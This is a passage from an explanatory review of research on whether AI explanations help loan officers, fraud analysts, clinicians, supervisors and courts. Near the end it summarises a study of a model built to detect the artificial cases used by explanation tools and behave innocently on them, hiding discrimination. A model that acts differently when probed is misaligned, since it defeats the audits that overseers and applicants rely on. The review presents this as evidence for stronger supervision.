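An explanation may also affect how its reader judges the next borrower. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) tested this with an online investment game played by 607 people. The investor can keep 10 units of money or lend them, ending up with 20 if the borrower repays and none otherwise. Lending is therefore profitable on average only if the chance of repayment is above 50%.

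The borrowers were real people who had said in an earlier study whether they would repay. Investors saw ten facts about each one: seven personality traits, such as patience and competitiveness, plus gender and whether the person had older or younger siblings. Bauer and colleagues chose these facts because they help predict repayment and because investors were unlikely to have strong views about them.

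The game had three stages:

1. Investors made ten decisions on their own.
2. They made 20 more with an AI that predicted whether each borrower would repay. About half of them also saw LIME explanations, with a green bar for each fact that favoured repayment and a red bar for each that counted against it.
3. They decided again about the ten borrowers from the first stage, without the AI.

Nobody learned the outcome of any decision until the end, so results could not have caused investors to treat the same borrowers differently in the last stage. Both groups had used the same AI, so any difference between them in how their decisions changed would come from the explanations.

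The explanations changed how much weight investors gave to the facts about borrowers, both while the bars were on the screen and afterwards. The lasting changes were uneven, as investors took up what fitted their existing beliefs more readily than what contradicted them. Misconceptions could therefore survive and even build up. Bauer and colleagues also found effects on decisions in related areas that the AI had not covered.

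In a companion study, 153 property industry experts estimated asking prices for German apartments. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's predictions, and some also saw SHAP explanations. The effect was in the same direction as in the main study, so it is not limited to laypeople playing an abstract game.

If the model has found a real link between patience and repayment, an investor who learns of it this way will make better decisions. But the model in the game was right about only 69.8% of the borrowers, and the mathematical results showed that an explanation of one prediction may guarantee little about the next.

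A loan officer who learns from the software's explanations gives the bank a weaker independent check on that software. Bauer and colleagues imagine an officer whose software relies heavily on how applicants charge their smartphones. The officer may start to believe that charging habits reveal character, and apply that belief to cases the software never scored. An investigator would find no trace of the software in those files. When the officer does agree with the software, it may be partly because of what they learned from it.

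In an earlier version of the paper, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021) found that the changes in belief also depended on how much people trusted the AI's accuracy. They warned that explanations could reinforce stereotypes and suggested keeping sensitive personal information out of explainable systems. But if a bank removed gender from the explanations and left it in the model, its officers would lose the information that led some of Chan's participants to override the AI.

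### From online participants to loan officers

Chan, Belton and Bauer and their colleagues assigned participants at random, so their experiments are good evidence that pay and explanations can cause these effects, but weaker evidence of how large the effects would be in a bank. The larger bonus in Chan's experiment was a dollar, and Bauer's investors earned an average of $1.52 from their decisions. A loan officer may have a salary, a reputation and a legal duty at stake, which could be a stronger reason to read an explanation or to avoid learning what it contains.

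In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2012) ran experiments with commercial bank loan officers, without any AI. Strong pay incentives made the officers screen applications more carefully and lend more profitably, but incentive contracts also distorted judgement and beliefs, even among officers with many years' experience. Pay could therefore plausibly affect which explanations professionals choose to read.

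The simplified models also limit the conclusions. The FCA's researchers used a small decision tree whose rule fits in a sentence, while a bank's model may have hundreds of inputs that interact. Stating that model's whole rule would be impossible, and a short list of factors would leave out much more than it would for the tree. The sessions, like those with clinicians, were also too short for participants to learn where the system tends to fail.

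Experiments with professional lenders have mostly studied questions other than the effect of explanations. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors to review simplified versions of real applications, with a bonus of $0.10 for each correct decision. Some lenders saw no AI score, some saw the exact score, and some saw only whether the score was above a threshold, but none were given reasons for the score.

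When lenders saw only whether a score was above a 50% threshold, they were 4 percentage points more accurate than with the exact score and 6 points more accurate than without AI. They also decided about 7% faster than with the exact score. Hiding the exact score can help when lenders weigh it badly. An overcautious lender might approve an applicant with a score of 90% but refuse one with 55%, although the second is also more likely than not to repay. A lender who sees only that both scores are above 50% may approve both.

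The lenders in this experiment knew nothing useful that the AI did not, so they had little reason to depart from its advice. An officer who knows about an applicant's training programme may have such a reason, but a yes-or-no signal cannot show whether the model misread the gap in employment. The signal also gives the officer no explanation to offer a refused applicant. The display that produces the most accurate decisions may therefore be poor at justifying them, unless the bank keeps the reasons elsewhere.

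In *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Hoong and Dreyfuss registered a follow-up with loan underwriters that adapts the signal to each person's past decisions. In *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* (2025), Su registered a trial that gives an AI assistant to a random group of loan officers and compares approval rates and loan performance. The trial can show whether the assistant helps, but it does not separate the effect of its explanations from that of its recommendations. *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, by Chen, Cheng and colleagues, studied what human officers add to AI in small-business lending, but it did not compare explanations either. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers did better when encouraged to question the AI, which is an instruction to the officer rather than an explanation of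 the model.

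## Studies inside working banks and hospitals

In at least one field experiment, explanations helped professional lenders. Wang, Zhang and Lu, in *The Power of Disagreement*, had human evaluators and an algorithm assess loan applications together. They varied how much the evaluators knew about each applicant and whether the evaluators saw the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation. In all four combinations, the evaluators first decided alone, then saw the recommendation and made a final decision.

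The Arizona State University article describes the experiment as encouraging loan officers to question the AI, but the researchers did this by showing some evaluators an explanation, not by instructing them to question it. Lu said in the article that showing them the rationale did not substantially increase how often they disagreed with the algorithm. Seeing the rationale changed which recommendations they overrode, so that more of the overrides corrected a mistake.

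If evaluators override 40 recommendations, for example, and 25 of the overrides correct a mistake while the other 15 introduce one, the lender makes 10 fewer errors than the algorithm would alone. If only 15 correct a mistake, the lender makes 10 more. A bank that monitored only its override rate could not distinguish between these cases.

Evaluators seem to have chosen better because they noticed when the algorithm's signals did not fit together, which the researchers call self-contradiction. For instance, the algorithm might recommend refusal but list factors that mostly favour approval. Evaluators were more likely to disagree with a self-contradictory recommendation, and more likely to be right when they did. Differences between how evaluators and the algorithm made decisions led to more disagreement but not to better decisions, and too much disagreement made decisions worse.

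Lenders might get part of this benefit from seeing the algorithm's confidence instead of an explanation. When factors point in opposite directions, the case is often close, and algorithms tend to make more mistakes on close cases. Showing the algorithm's confidence might therefore flag many of the same applications. On chest X-rays, Chapagai and colleagues found that a model's confidence separated correct alarms from false ones better than its heat maps did. None of the four lending scenarios tested confidence as a substitute for the rationale.

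*To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, Lu's summary of his own research, reports that the rationale made the collaboration more valuable when evaluators had rich information about the applicant and less valuable when they had little. Those with little information may have had nothing to check the algorithm's factors against. That would fit the experiments with clinicians, in which explanations seemed to help most when clinicians could check them against the patient.

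Final decisions were better than those made by the evaluators or the algorithm alone, for both approvals and refusals. Lu said working together reduced rejections of creditworthy applicants without significantly increasing approvals of people who later defaulted. He credited this to the collaboration as a whole and gave no figures in the interview, so it is unclear how much the rationale contributed.

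### Default rates at a microloan company

Lu and Zhang ran a similar field experiment with a large Asian microloan company (*1 + 1 > 2?*, 2025). Some evaluators had 12 ordinary facts about each applicant, such as income and payment history. Others had about 60 more, including alcohol and tobacco purchases, phone use, online game spending, and how often the applicant visited malls or hospitals. *Better together* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2025) gives the following default rates.

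| Who decided | Default rate |
|---|---|
| The company before it introduced AI | 12.8% |
| Evaluators with the larger file, no AI | 10.6% |
| AI alone, with the larger file | 5.2% |
| Evaluators with the larger file, AI and explanations | 3.1% |

The last two rows differ by 21 defaults per 1,000 loans. Evaluators did not improve on the AI with only the larger file or only the explanations, which suggests that those with the larger file needed the explanations to do so. Lu and Zhang found that having both led evaluators to reconsider an application. The evaluators connected the new facts with others that the evaluation had overlooked, some of which could correct the AI's mistake.

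A default rate covers only the loans a lender makes, so a lender can lower it by refusing more applicants. The business school's article doesn't report approval rates, which would help show whether this happened. Many banks also don't hold data on their customers' movements and tobacco purchases, and when the file left out such data, the explanations did not help evaluators beat the AI.

The AI relied heavily on online gaming, which is more common among men, and this biased its decisions by gender. Evaluators who saw explanations narrowed the gender gap. But in another microlending study, Lu and other colleagues found that human evaluators were biased in favour of women. Some of the narrowing could therefore be one bias offsetting another, which could happen without anyone understanding the explanation.

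The two papers share two authors and have nearly the same design, so they should not count as fully independent confirmations of each other.

### Fraud analysts reviewing real transactions

Two trials with professional fraud analysts had less favourable results. The analysts reviewed payments to a large online merchant, whose model automatically approves payments with a low risk score and declines those with a high one. Analysts decide most of the cases in between.

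Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, gave three analysts past transactions from this middle range. The analysts worked first with the transaction data alone, then with the model's risk score added, and finally with a list of six factors added, each coloured green if it lowered the score or red if it raised it. The lists came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, the last of these a feature-attribution method for models built from decision trees. Half of the transactions were fraudulent, a far higher share than the analysts would normally see.

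In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) repeated the trial with the same merchant and analysts, but made it more like the real job. About 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, which was the actual rate. Analysts could pass a suspicious transaction to a senior colleague, as they normally can, and they reviewed 500 transactions in each condition instead of 200 or 300.

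The researchers also measured the money lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. They assumed that a genuine $100 purchase is worth $400 to the merchant, including the customer's future purchases. Blocking it costs $80 on average, because many customers pay another way or come back later. Approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs $300. In a batch of 20 such purchases, three of them fraudulent, missing one fraud would lose 4.4% of the possible value, and blocking one genuine purchase would lose 1.2%.

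| What analysts saw | Accuracy, first trial | Seconds per decision, first trial | Accuracy, second trial | Value lost, second trial | Seconds per decision, second trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
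| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| Data, score and random factors | Not tested | Not tested | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| Data, score and irrelevant details | Not tested | Not tested | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

In the first trial, analysts became less accurate when they saw the score, and adding explanations seemed to recover much of that loss. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe this improvement as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that it was not. Jesus and colleagues had chosen their sample size to detect differences of 15 percentage points, so they could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

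In the second trial, no explanation method significantly reduced the money lost or improved accuracy compared with the score alone. SHAP slowed analysts by 16 seconds per decision and TreeInterpreter by 14. Analysts caught 49% of the fraud with the score alone and between 38% and 41% with the three real explanation methods. Each condition had only about 75 fraudulent transactions, so that drop could be due to chance.

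The score lowered accuracy in the first trial and raised it in the second, probably partly because the mix of cases differed. In the second trial, seeing the score led analysts to approve 81% of transactions instead of 72%. Approving more raises accuracy when 85% of transactions are genuine, but not when half are fraudulent. An analyst who approved everything in the second trial would have been 85% accurate, more accurate than the real analysts were in any condition. But if fraudulent and genuine purchases were of similar size, that analyst would have lost about 13% of the possible value, more than the real analysts lost in any condition. A bank that judged explanations by accuracy alone could therefore easily choose the wrong display.

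The score saved 28 seconds per decision, about 22 of them through fewer referrals. Amarasinghe and colleagues counted ten minutes for each transaction that an analyst referred to a senior colleague, and the share referred fell from 5.9% to 2.2%. Whether fewer referrals are an improvement depends on whether analysts had good reason to be more confident, and the money lost did not fall significantly.

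Explanations made analysts even more confident. They said they were certain of their decision over 10 percentage points more often than with the score alone, and they rated their information more highly. In the last two conditions in the table, the lists contained either factors picked at random or useless details such as the last two digits of an internet address. With these lists, analysts were less confident than with real explanations and rated their information as worse than with no explanation at all, yet their decisions were about as good. The analysts could recognize sensible explanations, but these did not help them find fraud.

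LIME's lists varied little from case to case. One factor appeared in about 90% of them in the first trial, and analysts were less likely to say that LIME helped them decide faster. On a small set of shared transactions, analysts agreed with one another more often with LIME (85% of the time) than with SHAP (64%), but they were no more accurate.

Both trials had only three analysts, and they all saw the conditions in roughly the same order. In the second trial, they saw SHAP first among the explanations and the random factors near the end, by which time they may have learned to ignore the lists. That could explain why SHAP took longer to read. Because of the order, some of the difference between working with and without the score may also reflect practice.

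In interviews, the analysts asked to see how the highlighted factors related to past decisions, so that they could learn when to trust those factors. They also wanted the software to use the explanation to bring the relevant entries forward on the screen, instead of adding another list to read.

### Where bank staff improve on a model

An explanation can improve a decision only if the person reading it has something to add. Chen and colleagues studied records from a small-business lender whose loan officers decide after seeing an AI's recommendation. Officers added more profit when they collected and used soft information, meaning knowledge that is hard to put in a database, such as an impression of how an owner runs the business. They added less when they were mentally tired, were averse to algorithms, or had interests that conflicted with the company's.

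The company's model uses 20,000 variables, according to the team's slides, *The value of Man in AI and Man*, so a list of six factors would leave out nearly all of them. An officer who has visited a shop and found it busy would want to know whether the model already reflected this through card payments or some other record, but could not tell from a short list. Chen and colleagues did not compare officers with and without explanations, so their study does not show whether a better list would help.

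Costello, Down and Mehta also ran a field experiment on what lenders add to a machine's credit score, giving half the lenders discretion to depart from it. The experiment did not vary what lenders knew about how the model produced the score.

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) compared investment advice from an AI alone with advice over which a human banker had the final say, at a large European savings bank. The banker's involvement did not make the advice worse, and it made customers more likely to follow it, especially when the decision was riskier. Customers ended up better off financially because the advice was good. They would presumably also follow bad advice more readily when a banker is involved, which makes it more important that the banker can recognise a bad recommendation. The experiment did not test whether explaining the AI helps bankers or customers.

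### Radiologists whose AI gave no reasons

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) is a study of radiologists at work in three departments of a major US hospital. The radiologists used AI tools to diagnose breast and lung cancer and to assess bone age, a measure of how mature a child's skeleton is. The tools' results often differed from a radiologist's first judgement and came without reasons, which left the radiologists less certain than before.

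Radiologists in only one of the three departments consistently took the AI's results into account in their final judgements. They made an effort to relate the results to their own knowledge. Radiologists in the other two departments did not, and although they also formally reviewed the AI's output, it had no effect on their diagnoses.

The study suggests that a lack of reasons causes problems in radiologists' daily work, as well as being something they mention in surveys. It does not show that a heat map or a written reason would have solved these problems. One department managed without an explanation, so the time and effort radiologists can spend on a disagreement may matter as much as what the software displays. The departments also differed in their tools and tasks, and the researchers observed them without assigning anyone to a condition.

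In an experiment with radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*) found that AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, although contextual information did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and also treated them as independent of the information they already had. Suppose a radiologist suspects pneumonia because of a shadow, and the AI then reports a high probability of pneumonia because of the same shadow. The radiologist should become only a little more confident, because the AI has added a second reading of the same evidence. An explanation that showed the shared evidence might prevent this double counting, but the experiment did not test explanations.

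An earlier medical trial came closer to testing explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe a 2018 study in which Lundberg and colleagues asked five anaesthetists to judge from recorded surgery data whether a patient was at risk of low blood oxygen. The anaesthetists did better with a model's prediction and SHAP values than on their own. The study didn't test them with the prediction alone, so the prediction may account for all of the improvement.

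Alerts for sepsis or deterioration could provide better evidence, because hospital software can record whether a nurse opened the list of factors behind each alert and what treatment followed. None of the studies described here used such records. Staff may open explanations most often for patients who already worry them, so a link between opening an explanation and changing treatment would not show that the explanation caused the change. A hospital could test whether it did by attaching explanations to a random half of its alerts.

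### What changes outside the laboratory

Bank staff may have less time to read explanations than participants in an experiment usually have. *Attention Constraints and Financial Inclusion* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022) found that loan officers at a major Chinese bank whose attention was stretched were more likely to reject applicants of low social and economic status without careful review. The study did not involve AI, but explanations also take time to read. The 16 seconds that SHAP added to each fraud decision would amount to 80 minutes over 300 decisions. If officers skip explanations for the applicants they are quickest to reject, the explanations will not protect the people most at risk of a careless refusal.

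People also put in less effort when they expect to learn little. In a field experiment that Lu summarises, 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications, and the researchers varied how many applicants had used a language model to write theirs. When 60% to 75% had done so, the applications became hard to tell apart, and evaluators put in less effort and made worse decisions. LIME's repetitive lists may have had a similar effect on the fraud analysts, though neither trial measured effort directly.

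Experienced staff can check an explanation against better knowledge, but they may also be less willing to consider it. Lu told the W. P. Carey School that experienced people and experts in particular tend to distrust AI. Liu (2022), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, found that small-business loan officers use striking figures as warnings to decide where to investigate further. An explanation that highlighted a different figure could send them elsewhere, which would help if the model had found something they had missed and waste time if it had not.

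The fraud analysts said an important difference between the trial and their job was that the trial gave them no feedback. At work, they learn over time how their decisions turned out. With feedback, they might have learned which highlighted factors were worth following. Loan officers would find this harder, because a borrower may take months to default and the bank rarely learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

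Pay also affected who looked at the explanations in Chan's experiment. Chen and colleagues found that loan officers' soft information was more valuable when the company judged them on both the number and the quality of the loans they approved. Officers rewarded only for volume have little reason to read anything that might slow them down.

A lender can also change how responsible its staff feel without explaining the model. In another microlending field experiment that Lu summarises, evaluators saw a prompt that presented them as the primary authority in the decision. They processed information more deeply, used the AI's recommendations more selectively and felt more personally responsible, without making worse decisions. Such a prompt could be a cheap alternative or addition to explanations for a lender that wants staff to stand behind their decisions, but officers would not learn from it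 why the model refused someone.

Very few studies have varied the explanation in a real workplace. Of the studies described here, only the two lending experiments by Lu and his colleagues did so. The fraud trials used real analysts and real data, but the transactions were old and the decisions had no consequences. Amarasinghe and colleagues say that even trials like these are rare, and field studies were just as rare in Jackson and colleagues' review of clinical research.

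The bank trial that Su registered could add to this evidence. Its planned sample is 200 loan officers and 5,000 applications. A hundred officers will work without the AI assistant, 50 will use one version and 50 will use another. The registration does not include a description of how the versions differ. If one gives reasons and the other only a recommendation, the trial could measure how the reasons affect real lending decisions. It is due to end in September 2027.

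## What supervisors, validators and courts get from explanations

A loan officer can compare an explanation with one applicant's file. Supervisors and validators have to judge whether a bank uses a model properly across thousands of applicants, and a court may have to work out why a single decision made months earlier went wrong. Supervisors, validators and courts can ask for test results, internal records and outcome data as well as explanations, and they can often answer their questions more directly with this other evidence.

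### Strict rules for the least explainable models

The paper by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues comes from the Financial Stability Institute, the arm of the Bank for International Settlements that advises financial supervisors. It lists five limitations of explanation methods:

- An explanation may not match how the model reached its decision.
- A small change in the data can produce a very different explanation.
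- An explanation may not hold for a wider population.
- Nobody has a generally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.
- A misleading explanation can look plausible.

The lack of an accepted measure is especially awkward for supervisors. They can check a model's default predictions against later defaults, but no later event will show whether its list of factors was right.

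Guidelines on model risk management make the problem worse, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out. Banks have to rate each model's risk and apply the rules more strictly to riskier models. Complexity and effect on customers both raise a model's rating, so an opaque lending model will probably get a high one. Banks therefore have to provide the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain.

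National authorities differ on what a bank should do when it cannot meet the demand. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells firms to treat a vendor's model they do not fully understand as unfit for purpose. Japan's regulator accepts that validators may have to work from the best information available.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose letting a bank use a model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. The bank would have to add safeguards, such as frequent stability tests, monitoring of outputs, closer human oversight and automatic cut-offs for extreme conditions. If the model could seriously harm customers or the bank, the bank should also be ready to stop using it quickly.

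Supervisors are more cautious about models that determine a bank's capital, the cushion it must keep against losses. They could allow complex models only for certain kinds of loan, or set a stricter floor under the result. Suppose the standard method requires £100 million of capital and the bank's own model suggests £60 million. With a floor of 80% of the standard figure, the bank must hold at least £80 million. The floor limits the damage from a faulty model even if nobody understands the fault. A refused borrower has no comparable protection, because the lender's decision is either to approve or to refuse.

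The exemption would rely heavily on performance tests, and a model can do well on those for bad reasons, as Ribeiro and colleagues' text classifier did. Tests on data from a different source might also have exposed the classifier's fault, so the choice of tests would matter a lot. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues add that supervisors will need to train their staff to assess what banks submit, and that even readable models can be hard to understand.

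### What firms say they understand

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the Bank of England and FCA survey cited earlier, drew on 118 firms. Of those using AI or planning to, 34% said they understood it completely and 46% said they understood it only partially.

Yet 81% of the firms using AI employed some explanation method, and 64% used SHAP. A firm can have such tools and still not think it understands its models. The survey cannot show whether the tools helped, since the same firms might have understood even less without them.

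Most firms also named three or more people or bodies as accountable for particular uses of AI, although 84% of firms using AI had an accountable person for their overall approach to it. Firms most often named executives (72%), followed by developers and data scientists (64%) and the business staff who use the systems (57%), and a single explanation is unlikely to suit all three groups.

The regulators published a new edition of their survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. It covered 196 firms, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). This time the survey separated systems that firms had built from those they had bought. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that 77% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of their own systems,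 but only 24% claimed it of third-party systems. For third-party systems, 81% relied on contracts and vendor assurances.

Third-party products made up 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material, up from 35% in 2024. The regulators warned against comparing the surveys directly because the respondents and scope differed, so the figures do not establish that firms understand their AI less than before. When asked about governance, 54% of respondents selected applying model risk management to vendors' models as a difficulty, more than selected any other difficulty.

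When a vendor supplies both the model and the explanation, the bank's validator depends on one company for both, and that company has a reason to make both look good. Running the product on the bank's own past cases would give the validator some independent evidence. Many firms seem not to do enough of this sort of checking. DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms that completed the full survey had AI policies or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews.

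### Tests of the tools that specialists use

FinRegLab, an American non-profit research organisation, tested explanation tools on two tasks that lenders must do: choosing the reasons for an adverse action notice and checking whether a model treats groups fairly. It collaborated with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, who also worked on the credit-bureau simulation described earlier. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022) reports the results.

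The team built several models to predict serious delinquency on credit cards, from a simple logistic regression to complex models with hundreds of inputs. Seven technology companies applied their own tools to these models, and the team added open-source methods such as SHAP and LIME. To test faithfulness, the team altered the inputs that a tool identified as the main reasons for a refusal and checked whether the prediction changed more than when they altered random inputs.

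Some tools did well on this test, even with the complex models. But no tool was best at everything, and different tools could produce different reasons for the same refusal. This disagreement is partly unavoidable because credit files contain many inputs that measure nearly the same thing. If two inputs both reflect how much of a credit limit someone uses, one tool may attribute the refusal to the first and another to the second.

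Explanations did less well on fairness. The better tools could identify the inputs that contributed most to differences between groups, but removing those inputs did little to narrow the differences and could make the model less accurate, probably because other inputs carried much of the same information. Software that searched through many alternative models found some that had smaller differences and were nearly as accurate. A compliance officer who wants a fairer model would therefore learn more from such a search than from a list of the inputs behind the differences.

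These tests are good evidence that a lender can find reasons that are fairly faithful to a complex model. They are weaker evidence about how well compliance staff would do, because specialists from the companies ran their own tools and knew that researchers would evaluate them. A bank employee using a default installation might do worse.

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use such tools to look for common faults in a model and its data, then surveyed 197 more. Some used SHAP, and others used a generalised additive model, a readable model that shows the effect of each input as a separate curve.

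The researchers had planted faults in the data. For one fault, they replaced the ages of some high-income people with 38, the average age, so the model learned that being 38 predicts a high income. Someone who read the age chart carefully could have noticed the odd jump at 38 and looked for its cause.

The data scientists often trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Some treated a chart as proof that the model was sound, or invented an explanation for a strange pattern. They made these mistakes with the readable model too, which weakens the argument that replacing opaque models would solve the problem. The participants were not bank validators, who have more time and are supposed to look for faults, and the software has changed since 2020.

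Later experiments had similar results. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues gave people feature attributions and asked them to decide whether image classifiers were fit to sell. The participants failed to identify defective models from the attributions and relied mainly on whether the predicted labels looked right. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues trained models to rely on irrelevant signals. The explanations were of little use to someone who did not already know which signal to look for, especially if it was hard to see, like a blurred background. Some attributions also indicated that a model relied on a signal it did not use.

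Validators often have to find faults that nobody has suspected, and these results suggest that explanations are of little help with this. They may be more useful for checking a specific suspicion, such as that a chest X-ray model relies on a hospital's watermark, but removing the watermark and rerunning the model is a more reliable test.

When explanation methods give different results, practitioners have no agreed way to choose between them. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* and found that they often used rules of thumb, such as preferring a familiar method. Two validators could follow the same bank's procedures and report different reasons for the same refusal.

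### Opposed interests

Data scientists debugging their own model want its explanation to be true, but a lender explaining a refusal also has an interest in avoiding reasons that may invite a lawsuit. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that most legal demands for explanations arise in adversarial situations, where the party giving the explanation and the party receiving it have opposed interests.

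They start from the fact that a complex model has no single correct explanation. Whoever explains a decision must choose a method, its settings and the cases to compare with, and different reasonable choices produce different explanations. The lender makes all these choices, so it can try several explanations and present the one that suits it best. The applicant cannot show that this explanation is wrong, because there is no agreed standard to judge it by.

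In the earlier examples, debt was the leading reason for the refusal when the applicant was compared with the average applicant, and credit history was the leading reason when the comparison was with approved applicants. A lender that did not want to discuss how it measures debt could choose the second comparison without lying or altering the model. A supervisor who repeated the calculation with the lender's settings would get the same answer.

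A dishonest lender could go further and design a model to fool the explanations. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that discriminated by race or sex in decisions about real people. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial variations of a case, which often look unlike any real person. The model detected these artificial cases and used a harmless input for them, so the explanations could point to that input and hide the discrimination. This requires deliberate fraud, which is probably much rarer than a convenient choice of settings.

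Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc methods are unsuitable for achieving the law's transparency aims in adversarial situations, and that lawmakers should say what they want explanations to achieve and consider other ways to achieve it. Their argument is strongest for an applicant who receives one notice and has no access to the model. It is weaker for validators, who work for the bank and can run the model themselves, though they may also face pressure to approve a profitable product.

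Supervisors are in a better position than applicants because they do not have to rely on the explanation alone. They can require a lender to commit to a method and comparison group in advance, hand over its data, and let them rerun decisions. Slack and colleagues' model discriminates against real applicants, so comparing its decisions for real applicants of different races would expose it. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that American bank examiners already have tools to make sure that AI systems operate safely.

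A supervisor can detect faulty notices with a small sample. Suppose 5% of a lender's notices give a main reason that differs from the one its declared method would produce. If the supervisor picks 60 refusals at random and recalculates the reasons, the chance that all 60 match is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so the supervisor would find at least one mismatch about 95% of the time. This check only detects departures from the declared method and can't show that the method was a good choice.

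A supervisor with that much access could also skip the explanation and rerun applications with altered inputs, the kind of direct test that Bilodeau and colleagues examined. Explanations may still help supervisors decide which tests to run first, especially for a model with hundreds of inputs. A vendor may also refuse access, and a supervisor may lack the staff to use it.

### Cases about lenders' reasons

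In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company that used AI models to assess applicants. She alleged that one model used the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest had also automatically refused applicants who were neither US citizens nor green card holders, and had not properly tested its models for unfair effects. Campbell also said that Earnest did not always give refused applicants accurate reasons.

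The stated reasons were therefore a breach in their own right, but they did not establish the rest of the case. An accurate notice might have listed the college's default rate, but showing that this factor affected Black applicants more than White ones would still have required data on many applicants. Anyone with access to the lender's system could read the immigration rule without an explanation method, because it was a fixed instruction.

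The remedy also focused on how Earnest runs its models. The company had to adopt written policies, test its models for fair lending risks and report to the attorney general. Because the case ended in a settlement, no court decided whether the allegations were true. Since the 2026 changes to Regulation B, claims of unequal effects like these depend more on state law.

A plausible reason for a decision can prove little about why it was made, as a case without any AI shows. In November 2023 the CFPB ordered Citibank to pay $25.9 million in penalties and compensation for discriminating against credit card applicants whom its employees took to be Armenian American, often because their surnames ended in "-ian" or "-yan". Employees concealed the discrimination by giving the applicants false reasons for the refusals, and one employee asked in an internal email for reasons to use. The bank's internal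 records helped to expose the discrimination.

In 2019 some customers of the Apple Card, which Goldman Sachs issued, complained that women had received much lower credit limits than their husbands. New York's Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no unlawful discrimination but criticised the card's customer service and lack of transparency.

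Better explanations could have helped the couples who complained, for example by showing that spouses who share their finances may still have different credit histories. But explanations could not have settled whether the lender discriminated against women in general, and a suspicious customer would have had little reason to accept the lender's word. The department could answer the question of discrimination because it had the authority to obtain the data.

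### How jurors judge clinicians who use AI

Few courts have had to decide whether a doctor was negligent in following or rejecting AI advice, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited 2,000 American adults for *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* Each read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI system's treatment recommendation. The recommendation was for either standard or non-standard care, and the patient was harmed in every version.

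Participants judged doctors who accepted AI advice to give standard care more leniently than those who rejected it. Doctors who rejected advice to give non-standard care, and gave standard care instead, got no similar benefit. A doctor worried about liability would thus have a reason to follow AI advice that matches normal practice, and less reason than lawyers might expect to fear following advice that departs from it.

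In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) had 1,334 participants read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had caught the abnormality, and whether participants learned how often the AI makes mistakes. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

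| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI caught it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI caught it, but 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In both cases, participants judged the radiologist more harshly for overruling a correct alarm, which gives radiologists a reason to accept doubtful alarms whatever the explanation shows. When participants knew that half the alarms were false, the share siding with the patient fell by 24 percentage points in the brain bleed case but by less than 6 points in the cancer case, so the same information may not help every radiologist.

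A hospital can get such an error rate from its own monitoring, without any explanation of an individual result. Neither experiment tested whether a heat map or a written reason would change jurors' verdicts. A heat map that highlighted the missed bleed might work against the radiologist, because the mistake would look obvious afterwards. It might also help the radiologist if it highlighted an irrelevant area, which would have been a good reason to dismiss the alarm. Participants in both studies read short descriptions on their own, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case together.

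### Disputes over insurance denials

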